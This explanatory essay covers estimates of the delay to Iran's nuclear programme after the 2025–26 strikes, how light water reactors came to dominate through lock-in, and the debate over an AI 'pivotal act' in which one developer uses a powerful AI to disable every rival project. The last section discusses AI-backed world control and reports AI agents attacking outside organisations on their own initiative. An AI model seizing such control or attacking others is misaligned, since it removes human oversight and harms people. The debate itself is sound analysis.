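| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to build weapons | Arms Control Association |
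| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence, summer 2025 | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three bombed sites | Arms Control Association |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | Months | Time to resume enrichment | Arms Control Association |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years, probably closer to two | Delay to the programme | Military Times |
| US intelligence agencies, after the June 2025 strikes | Nine to twelve months, up from three to six | Time needed to build one bomb | The Straits Times |

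These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Just Security makes a similar point about the early American statements. Iran might need years to rebuild a large enrichment plant but only months to get a small number of surviving centrifuges running. Those might be enough if it still had its 60% uranium.

There are also good reasons to discount some of the estimates. The governments that ordered the strikes wanted them to look successful, and the Pentagon did not explain what intelligence its figure came from. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, did give a reason for saying "years". He told Congress that Iran had lost its only known facility for converting uranium into metal, according to Al-Monitor's *B-2 strikes set back Iran's nuclear program 1-2 years* (2025). If there was no hidden replacement, Iran would have to rebuild that facility even if it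 could enrich uranium again.

The last row of the table gives the clearest measure. It implies that the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to do so. When Iran gets a bomb also depends on when it makes that decision. If it waits ten years to decide, it will have no bomb for at least ten years, but the strikes might account for only a small part of that time.

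A second war began on 28 February 2026, and two months later the American estimate had not changed. The United States had mostly attacked conventional military targets, although Israel had hit some nuclear ones. Some analysts also thought there were few major nuclear targets left that could be destroyed easily and safely. The most important thing left was the enriched uranium, which was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

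### The missing uranium

Damaged centrifuges have to be repaired or replaced before they can be used again, but uranium keeps practically forever. In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed that slightly more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was still in tunnels at Isfahan, with some more at Natanz. By the agency's measure, 200 kilograms would be enough for about four bombs if enriched further.

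Nobody outside Iran can check this. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA withdrew them for their safety at the end of that month, and a few days later Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The IAEA report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) gives this chronology.

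Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station and other unbombed sites, but none of the bombed ones. In February 2026 the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, which it would normally check every month. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but not what anyone was doing there, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

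Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It told the IAEA about a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. It could monitor the machines and their parts under a 2015 agreement, but it lost track of them after Trump withdrew in 2018 and the agreement collapsed.

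The strikes therefore destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but also ended most of the inspections that could have shown what was left. Iran is legally obliged to let the inspectors back, and its refusal is the immediate reason they cannot work. But its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blames the loss of knowledge on the attacks. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, he rejects the idea that Iran should disclose where its materials are while its enemies are bombing it. Even a government with nothing to hide might worry that disclosing this would help its enemies choose targets.

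### The position in late 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

In late October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities (Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*). Gabbard had told Congress much the same earlier in the year, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. Even Israel does not claim that Iran is enriching uranium.

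The best evidence that the strikes have worked so far is that nobody has shown that Iran has resumed enrichment. In June 2025 Grossi thought it could do so within months, and well over a year has passed since then. But he was describing what Iran could do, and it may have chosen to wait. Fakti.bg's *IAEA* reports his warning that a lack of visible rebuilding is no substitute for access to the sites. Satellites are good at finding construction at a known site, but a small workshop in a tunnel would be much harder to spot.

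In its report of 13 November, the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, though this is not evidence that Iran had done so. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

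Israeli analysts still disagree on how long the attacks have delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts the delay at three to five years. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for the Israel Atomic Energy Commission for more than four decades, says in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage may delay the programme by no more than another two or three years.

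### Equipment, knowledge and motive

Asculai's reason is that Iran has all the people and knowledge it needs to rebuild, and most or all of the equipment. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, is less sure about the people. He told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and argued that killing scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

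Albright usefully distinguishes knowledge from know-how. A government can keep knowledge in documents and copy them, so destroying one laboratory erases little of it. Know-how is the skill of people who have done the work before and can tell why a part keeps failing. If enough of them die, their successors may have to repeat years of mistakes. But a large programme trains many people, and outsiders do not know who has taken over from the dead scientists. Asculai may therefore be too confident that Iran has all the personnel it needs, and nobody can say how many years of delay Albright's doubt implies.

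Know-how also helps explain why the attacks had different results. Syria had little of its own and never rebuilt its reactor. Iraq had enough to switch to another route after Osirak, and Iran had enough to replace its broken centrifuges after Stuxnet.

Attacks can also change what a government wants. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. A senior Iranian official said that killing scientists and damaging facilities would not stop the country's progress, according to the International Crisis Group. This suggests defiance, though Iran was also trying to pressure the United States in negotiations. In July 2026, American intelligence analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating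 Position* (2026). Asculai doubts that even a new government would give up the nuclear programme.

An attack could also persuade a government that the programme is not worth continuing, and Syria may be an example. There are too few cases to show which reaction is more common. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveyed past attacks on nuclear facilities and found that they were relatively rare.

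### The arithmetic of repeated strikes

If a strike gains only a few years, a state that wants to keep a technology away has to strike again. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each strike gains two years and has a 95% chance of success. Holding off the technology for 50 years would take 25 successes in a row. If the strikes are independent, the probability of that is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28.

So an attacker that almost always succeeds would still probably fail at least once. To have a 90% chance of getting through the 50 years without a failure, it would need each strike to succeed about 99.6% of the time. If each strike delayed the programme by ten years instead of two, the attacker would need only five successes, and its chance of achieving them all would rise to about 77%.

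The calculation assumes that the result of one strike doesn't affect the next, but in practice the target learns. Eslami says Iran built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, and those sites are now the hardest to destroy. If, in the illustration, the chance of success started at 95% and fell by one percentage point after each strike, the chance of 25 successes would be less than 1%.

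Assuming that strikes succeed or fail independently can also make the odds look too bad. Suppose the attacker's intelligence is equally likely to be good enough that every strike succeeds or only good enough that 90% do. The average success rate is still 95%, but the chance of 25 successes in a row is about 54%, compared with 28% if the strikes were independent, because one good source could help with every strike. The higher figure depends on an attacker that never fails being a realistic possibility, and the record gives little reason to think it is.

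The illustration also leaves out everything that might end the series early. The target might give up. The attacker's government might lose interest, run out of money or decide that another war is not worth it, and in the United States 50 years spans more than twelve presidential terms.

The attacker would also need to know when to strike again. Well over a year after the first strikes on Iran, outside governments do not know how many centrifuges it has left, and experts still disagree about how many years the strikes gained. A state that planned to strike every two years could easily attack a programme that was not recovering or give a recovering one too much time.

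## How one reactor design came to dominate nuclear power

A technology can stay dominant for decades without anyone enforcing its position, whereas a state that bombs a rival's nuclear programme to hold it back has to be ready to bomb it again. A brief advantage, or a temporary obstacle to a competitor, can put one technology so far ahead that later buyers keep choosing it for their own reasons. The design of nuclear power reactors is a standard example.

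Most power reactors are light water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Gas-graphite reactors slow the neutrons with graphite and carry the heat away with a gas. Heavy-water reactors use water that contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Graphite and heavy water absorb fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so early reactors of both kinds could run on natural uranium, while light water reactors need enriched fuel.

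Light water reactors now make up roughly 85% of the world's operating power reactors and about 90% of their capacity, including every commercial power reactor running in the United States and France. In the 1950s it was not obvious that they would dominate. Calder Hall, a British gas-graphite station, began supplying electricity in 1956, more than a year before Shippingport, the first large American light water station. France was also developing gas-graphite reactors, and Canada was working on heavy water reactors.

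### From submarines to power stations

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 2009, first published in 1990) traces the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a reactor for submarines, where compactness and reliability mattered more than the price of electricity. It tried light water in the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955, and liquid sodium in the *Seawolf*. The sodium system leaked, and the Navy soon replaced it with a light water reactor. The Navy's engineers then used their experience to build the Shippingport reactor. Cowan argues that light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market.

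The American government also spent heavily on nuclear power. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Around 40% of the Commission's research money went to power reactors, or very roughly 4 to 8% of all federal research spending. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study estimates that, up to 2005, this subsidy was worth at least as much as the Commission's whole research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972.

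Much of this help was open to any design, but light water was in the best position to use it. The United States already had enrichment plants built for the bomb, and it offered enriched fuel and cheap loans to European buyers. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. American utilities ordered many more because of the low prices. The US Department of Energy notes that most of the orders came before anyone knew what the plants really cost.

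The other designs then lost their customers. The French government gave up gas-graphite in 1969 and turned to light water reactors under an American licence. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, which draws on a history by Bupp and Derian, dates the last sale of a gas-graphite plant to 1967 and describes Canada's heavy-water design, CANDU, as the only rival left by 1975. That description must leave out the gas-cooled stations that Britain kept ordering for itself, which no other country bought.

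Being first to supply electricity was not enough, or gas-graphite reactors like those at Calder Hall would have won. Light-water reactors had the advantage of more engineering and money behind them, and a home market much larger than Britain's or France's.

### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur explained how a small lead can decide such a contest. His argument starts from increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers learn from each machine in use and improve the next one, or because users benefit from one another. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit when more of their neighbours use the same track gauge.

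Suppose there are two designs, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer. One kind values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each time a buyer adopts a design, its value to both kinds of buyer rises by 0.1. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever design is worth more to them at that moment.

At first everyone follows their own taste. If *a* buyers have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, someone who prefers B will nevertheless choose A once

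8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, or *a* − *b* > 20.

So once A leads by 21, both kinds of buyer choose it, and B never sells again. Likewise, if B gets 21 ahead, A never sells again. Before either gets that far ahead, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. It will almost certainly reach one limit or the other, after 441 adoptions on average, but even an observer who knows everyone's tastes can't predict which.

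Now suppose a government bans B for a while and then lifts the ban. Everyone who arrives during the ban has to take A.

| Adoptions during the ban on B | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 86% |
| 21 | 100% |

After 21 adoptions, A is worth 10.1 to the buyers who used to prefer B, while B is still worth 10. The ban has permanently settled the outcome, and the government no longer needs to enforce it.

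Early on, a small subsidy could still undo this. If B were worth 0.2 more, its natural supporters would return to it. But after another 100 adoptions of A, they would each need a subsidy of more than 10, which is more than B is worth to them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concludes that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily change the path. Economists call this situation lock-in, although it concerns a single market and not the wider future.

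### What the result depends on

Buyers in Arthur's model cannot wait, because their old machines wear out and they need a replacement at once. The ban's effect depends heavily on this assumption. About half of the first 21 buyers would prefer B. If those buyers could wait until the ban ended, A would lead by only 10 or 11, and their purchases of B would then erase most of that lead.

The model also assumes that the gains from adoption never run out. If each design stopped improving after 15 adoptions, A could gain at most 1.5, not enough to close the gap of 2 for someone who prefers B. The two designs would share the market indefinitely, and the effects of the ban would end soon after the ban did. Arthur accepts that technologies can coexist when their returns level off. If popularity makes a technology worse, a lead corrects itself. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive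 as builders use up the best dam sites.

Nobody owns the technologies in the model either, so no company can cut prices to win early customers. B also improves only when people in this market adopt it. In reality, another country might keep developing B, or another industry might solve B's main problem. Early car buyers could choose between petrol, steam and electric cars, and petrol cars came to dominate. But battery makers later improved batteries for phones and laptops, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric.

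A temporary ban is therefore most likely to have permanent effects if it covers the whole market, buyers need something immediately, and a substitute improves quickly with use. Sandberg adds that incumbents sometimes use bans on young technologies to create this kind of path dependence. The order in which technologies arrive can then matter long after all are available. But a ban cannot have this effect on a technology with no substitute, because people who want it have nothing else to adopt.

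### The keyboard and the critics

In the example above, A and B are mirror images, so society does equally well whichever one wins. The outcome would be worse if each adoption of B added 0.3 to its value instead of 0.1. A ban on B for the first 21 adoptions would still lead the market to settle on A. But after 100 adoptions, A would be worth only 20 to the buyers who prefer it, while B would have been worth 40 to the buyers who prefer B.

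The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that something like this had happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. August Dvorak later designed a layout that was supposedly much faster. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

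Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the factual basis of the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime Navy study. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page otherwise sympathetic to the layout, describes that study as biased at best and possibly fabricated. In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test for the American government and found no good reason to switch to Dvorak.

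Their more general argument concerns what path dependence is supposed to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees:

- In the first degree, early events determine the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any alternative.
- In the second, the outcome turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known this when they made the choice.
- In the third, the outcome is worse, and people had both the knowledge and a feasible way to do better.

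They accept that the first two are everywhere, but say that the third is rare and that nobody had convincingly documented a case of markets sustaining such an error. They argue that an avoidable mistake is also a chance to make money, because someone who owns the better technology can sell it at a loss to early buyers and recover the money from later ones. They cite home video, where Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Customers wanted longer recordings, and the rival VHS outsold it within months of launching in 1977.

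This shows that an early lead is not always decisive. It is weaker evidence about reactors, because a utility needs years to build one and runs it for decades, whereas a household can buy a different video recorder next time. General Electric and Westinghouse also took the kind of losses Liebowitz and Margolis describe by selling light water plants below cost, which showed that they expected later profits. But those profits depended on which design they owned, not on whether a neglected design would have been better.

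Their claim that such cases are rare also depends partly on how they define them. If all buyers would gain from switching but organising them costs too much, Liebowitz and Margolis say no feasible improvement exists. That is a reasonable test for a government deciding whether to intervene, but it means that a durable and regrettable outcome can count as efficient. Someone who wants to know whether a temporary ban will have lasting effects should worry about second-degree path dependence as much as third-degree.

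### Was light water worse?

Cowan writes that light water reactors are considered inferior to other technologies. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) makes the stronger claim that their dominance blocked solutions that were "both safer and more economical", but the evidence does not justify that much confidence.

Britain's experience was a test of the economic claim. In the 1960s its government chose a British gas-graphite design, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), over American light-water reactors. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* notes that people have called this one of the worst decisions a British government ever made. Dungeness B, an AGR station ordered in 1965, did not generate electricity until 1983. Britain chose light water for its next new type of station, Sizewell B.

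The British failure is not a fair test of what gas-graphite could have become. Britain built only 14 of these reactors, and several companies built them to different designs, so engineers had little chance to learn from repetition. With as many orders as light water received, the design might have improved a great deal. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims hypothetical path dependence and complain that no evidence could prove or refute them. They are right, but light water's good record today doesn't prove that it was the best choice either, because engineers have had most of their practice with it.

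The Soviet Union offers some independent evidence that light water reactors had advantages of their own. Its engineers developed their own versions without American licences or subsidies, alongside a graphite design. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which involved the graphite design, they relied mainly on light water. However, the Soviet navy also used light water reactors in submarines, so both countries may have adopted them for civilian power because of their military use.

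The fuel in a light-water reactor keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and it can melt if the cooling fails, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011. Some small gas-cooled reactors can lose this heat without pumps. Operators of a Chinese plant demonstrated this in 2023 by cutting off the cooling to each of its two reactors. But this works partly because the reactors are small, which tends to make their electricity more expensive.

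The Navy's choice was sensible given what people knew in the 1950s, when nobody could have shown that it would be wrong for power stations. That makes it at worst a case of second-degree path dependence. The decisions of the 1960s are harder to excuse, because utilities could have waited to learn the costs of the first plants, and governments could have paid for more trials of other designs, as Arthur recommends in such cases. But the Atomic Energy Commission had been funding several experimental reactor types since the 1950s, so it is unclear how much more a wise planner would have done.

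### Other designs by 2026

Other reactor designs never disappeared. India has kept building heavy-water reactors, which do not require enriched uranium. Canada helped with the early ones but ended its assistance after India's 1974 nuclear test, and Indian engineers continued without it. Russia has run a large sodium-cooled reactor since 1980 and put a second into commercial operation in 2016. The Chinese gas-cooled plant tested in 2023 entered commercial operation that December, 11 years after construction began.

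The United States moved more slowly. The industry's new generation of reactors around the turn of the century still evolved from light water designs, according to the Cato Institute (2025). American licensing rules had also developed around light water reactors, which made other designs slower and riskier to approve. In 2019 Congress told the regulator to write rules for other technologies. In December 2023 the regulator permitted construction of Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt and the first non-light-water reactor it had approved in more than 50 years. Two years later the regulator finished its safety review of Natrium, a sodium-cooled power station that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming.

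These projects show that light water's dominance is physically reversible. The knowledge needed to build other designs survived, and a government or a rich company can still pay to use it. But the projects have barely changed the market shares, and most reactors now under construction are light water. Natrium also shows how fuel supply can make it harder to switch designs. It needs uranium enriched to nearly 20%, about four times the level in ordinary reactor fuel. Because hardly any power reactors used such fuel, it had only one commercial supplier, in Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years.

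## Proposals to disable every rival AI project

Some writers on AI have considered a "pivotal act", in which the developer of one powerful AI system uses it to stop everyone else from building another. This would be far more drastic than what happened with light water reactors, which came to dominate without anybody having to destroy the alternatives. Nobody has attempted a pivotal act, so the evidence consists of arguments and thought experiments.

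### What counts as pivotal

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Arbital's reference page *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer would not qualify, because people would go on developing dangerous AI afterwards.

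Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards with a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Red aces are good for humanity and black ones are disastrous. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not. A joker that permanently stopped anyone from drawing an ace would still matter in a billion years, but Arbital calls it "not necessarily good". Its list of possible pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time.

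The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that many people use the term more loosely, for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter would rather drop the term because it draws an artificial line between pivotal acts and everything else. The commenter also argues that it encourages people to look for heroic actions, which is usually not how complex systems become safer.

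The line is blurry for delays. An act that gave researchers ten more years to make AI safe could easily decide the outcome if they otherwise had only one, but it might make little difference if they already had fifty.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people will survive only if some developer carries out a pivotal act. The chips that run AI are everywhere, he says, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, the leading developers would only postpone the danger if they all held back, and building a system too weak to be dangerous does nothing to stop a competitor from building a stronger one.

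The leader therefore has to use its AI to stop the others, and Yudkowsky thinks only a very powerful AI could do this. He denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", a way to stop them using an AI too weak to do serious harm. So the leader first has to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what its developers intend, for a system that could kill everyone. It has to succeed on the first dangerous attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

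His usual example of a pivotal act is to burn or melt all GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it to illustrate how much power a real pivotal act would need, which he thinks it slightly overstates. In an online discussion in late 2021, he called the example unrealistic because the machines melting the GPUs would have to operate safely all over the Earth, and aligning an AI for that would be much harder than aligning one for the easiest pivotal act he could see. He also admits that he chose the example partly because he can truthfully deny proposing it. This makes his position awkward to assess, because his critics end up debating an act he doesn't want anyone to carry out.

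The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If a safe AI could protect people against dangerous ones, its developer might not need to stop rival projects. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested that such an AI could help people recover from attacks and deter attackers, and that the leading project might also keep extending its lead. Most of the case for a pivotal act depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that a single hostile AGI would be enough to kill everyone, whatever other AGIs did.

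His premise about alignment has held up better. The Hindustan Times article *Making AI safer is not impossible* (September 2026) reports that AI systems from several companies have attacked outside organisations on their own initiative. A developer whose agents do that cannot safely trust one of them to disable every rival in the world.

### Why one blow would not be enough

If a developer destroyed every AI chip, companies could rebuild because, as with the bombed nuclear plants, the knowledge, the engineers and the motive would survive. One participant in the 2021 discussion thought that chip factories would be back within a generation, or that better algorithms would by then let people build AGI on old hardware. Another pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that people might design chips that the developer's system would not recognise as forbidden.

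Yudkowsky's version of the example therefore also prevents anyone from building new systems of the same kind. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock" rather than just cause a brief and costly delay.

But someone would have to keep watching and intervening to stop rivals from rebuilding. Governments would regard the developer as an enemy and try to seize or destroy its AI. A critic later concluded that any act that succeeded in stopping rivals would require the developer to become a world government backed by AGI. Others replied that the developer might find ways to avoid provoking governments, though they offered their suggestions as illustrations, not workable plans.

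The critic's conclusion is hard to dispute. The developer could not allow any government to become strong enough to resist it, so it would come close to being Bostrom's singleton, as the United States would have if it had kept its atomic monopoly by force. Arbital treats a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline pivotal act.

The forestaller can't avoid this by choosing something in between, such as enforcement for exactly twenty years. If researchers have not made AI safe by then, the enforcement has only delayed the danger. If the forestaller can extend the period, its power is still indefinite.

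Yudkowsky accepts that the political side is unsolved. He wrote in 2021 that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if alignment were not a problem, and that he did not expect the owners of the big AI companies or their governments to knowingly go along with it.

### Who would hold the unlock?

An unlock condition is a stated condition for ending a prohibition, with a named party who judges whether it has been met. Yudkowsky's phrase includes neither the condition nor the judge. The obvious condition is that somebody has solved alignment, but several parties could be the judge.

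If the developer decides when rival projects may resume, that power belongs to a private company with a commercial reason never to use it, since it would own the only powerful AI in the world. If a group of governments decides, they have to take control from the developer, the one party that could refuse them. The AI could end the shutdown itself once safety was "solved", but its makers would have to define "solved" correctly in advance, and any mistake might be permanent. A timer would be certain to end the shutdown, but might do so before AI had become safe.

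Even a well-meaning holder would have good reasons to wait. Yudkowsky argues that some failures of alignment will appear only once an AI is already dangerous, so tests on weaker systems can't rule them out. The holder would have to approve a system that nobody had been able to test fully. Unlocking too early might kill everyone, whereas waiting another year would mean losing that year's benefits, which are much harder to see. The same calculation would apply the next year. The ban might also forbid the experiments that researchers needed to meet the condition.

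Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the holder was waiting for the right time to lift the ban or would never lift it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that the holder is sincere and a 10% chance that it will never lift the ban, and that a sincere holder has a 5% chance of lifting it each year. If the ban still stands after 20 years, the probability that it will never end has risen only to about 24%. After 100 years it is about 95%. By the time people could be confident that the holder would never lift the ban, several generations would have lived under its power.

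Whether this amounts to lock-in depends on how likely the holder is to lift the ban, not on whether it could. The same was true of the council that renewed its ban every year.

### Critch's objections

AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, by which he means violating other people's property or threatening to.

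A team that planned to disable every rival AI project would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other institutions would then not want to work with it. As the team grew, its members would also come to distrust one another, because newcomers with different opinions might look like potential traitors. If the team did build a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves, which is when a rash decision would do the most damage. Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, since people prepared to attack other companies for the greater good might one day attack their own.

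Staff move between companies, so rivals would probably learn of the plan and fear for their property and safety. Critch expects them to respond by racing harder and taking more risks. The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* explores this with a simple game, but warns that the results had not been checked carefully. A version of the game with made-up numbers shows how it works.

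Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A project that races has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both. The first to build a safe AI gains 0.8 and the other gains nothing. If neither races, both get 0. The table gives one developer's expected result.

| What the rival does | Hold back | Race, if the winner shuts down the loser | Race, if both projects continue |
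|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Races | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.65 |

When neither developer can shut down the other, each does better by holding back whatever its rival does, because a second project adds a second chance of catastrophe. But if the winner will shut down the loser, a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Both would still be better off if neither raced, but now either one will race if it suspects the other will.

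The same numbers also support Yudkowsky. If both developers would race anyway, the shutdown reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, because only one project runs to the end. And if winning were worth more than 1, each would race with or without a shutdown, even if it expected the other to hold back. The game therefore supports Critch only if developers would have held back without the shutdown.

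His other objection is that the developer doesn't have to act alone. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. These outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have the means to shut down hardware in an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet, but he does not want AI companies to plan the shutdown.

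### The replies

On LessWrong, another discussion site, the researcher John Wentworth replied that demonstrations of danger often fail to produce bans. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly. Governments had not banned it, even though everyone knows what a plague looks like. He expected AI to be harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and far more money is at stake. He also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Wentworth thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed.

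Critch answered that this still judges the act in isolation, when an organisation able to carry it out would have to exist for years beforehand and would cause fear throughout. It is fair to count that harm, but Critch didn't make the comparison that Wentworth asked for. Wentworth gave no calculation to support his orders of magnitude either, and his estimate looks far too confident given that nobody had described a feasible act.

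Another commenter suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-intentioned team that happened to be able to carry one out should go ahead. This might avoid the problems with recruitment, but it would probably not reassure rivals, who would have to worry about every leading company instead of one.

In his sequel, Critch proposed that many institutions should bring about the same result piece by piece. He imagined states and companies making the internet much more secure and separately installing devices that could disable hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, what they would do to countries that refused monitoring, and whether "this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens". He said he used "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder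 because it was vague.

Yudkowsky was right that dividing the work among many institutions does not remove the need to compel those who refuse, but it does change who can abuse that power. If twenty states each control part of the system, any one of them can withdraw its part, whereas nobody outside the company could stop a system that a single company controlled.

The events of September 2026 give some evidence about Critch's prediction. After the attacks by AI agents, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown. The Hindustan Times article reports that American companies and authorities still disagreed about what to do, as did the United States and China, and that some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing. The attacks had thus persuaded the heads of rival companies more than the neutral outsiders Critch had in mind. A few weeks is too short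 a time to say he was wrong, but Wentworth's doubts look reasonable.

### Can the emergency be separated from the future?

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, agrees with the objection that no small group should have so much control over the future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there isn't one, he thinks whoever is in a position to prevent extinction has to do so, and should do it without leaving their "fingerprints" on the future.

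He proposes that the developer first end the period of acute risk, so that nobody can destroy the world with AGI. The developer would then let some healthy process that allows for moral growth decide what the future should be like, and make no lasting decisions in the meantime. To show why this matters, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time.

Extinction would be the most complete lock-in possible, since only one long-run outcome would remain. If Soares is right about the danger, an act that prevents extinction keeps far more options open than doing nothing, even if it puts a few people in charge for a while. This is the best argument for a pivotal act, but it doesn't show that the people in charge could avoid deciding anything important.

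Whoever disabled every rival AI project would have to decide which AI systems were dangerous, and therefore which research, companies and weapons could exist. They would also decide when the emergency was over and which process was healthy enough to take over. A vote of all living adults, a council of states and a panel of philosophers would probably lead to different futures. Soares sensibly rejects an immediate worldwide vote that would bind everyone forever, but rejecting it is already a choice about who decides.

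Some of these choices could be reversed later. If the group wrongly banned a useful medical AI, its successors could allow it, but too late for patients who had died without it. Other choices might be impossible to undo. A government that lost its army while resisting the ban might never recover its position. And if Arthur's model of competing technologies applies, the kinds of AI the group permitted could gain such a lead during the emergency that nobody would later switch to others.

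Soares offers reasons to trust the people involved. He says that people able to solve alignment tend to have good judgement, that most people would want to leave room for moral growth if they thought about it, and that all the serious alignment researchers he knows are trying to avoid leaving their own mark on the future. But those researchers have never had such power, so their current opinions are weak evidence of what they would do with it, or of what would happen if an army or a company's owners took it from them.

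The group could also be more rushed than Soares expects. A later writer points out that shutting down every outside project removes only the pressure from competitors. Internal pressure may remain, and could force the group to choose the goals of a far more powerful AI long before the group understands the choice.

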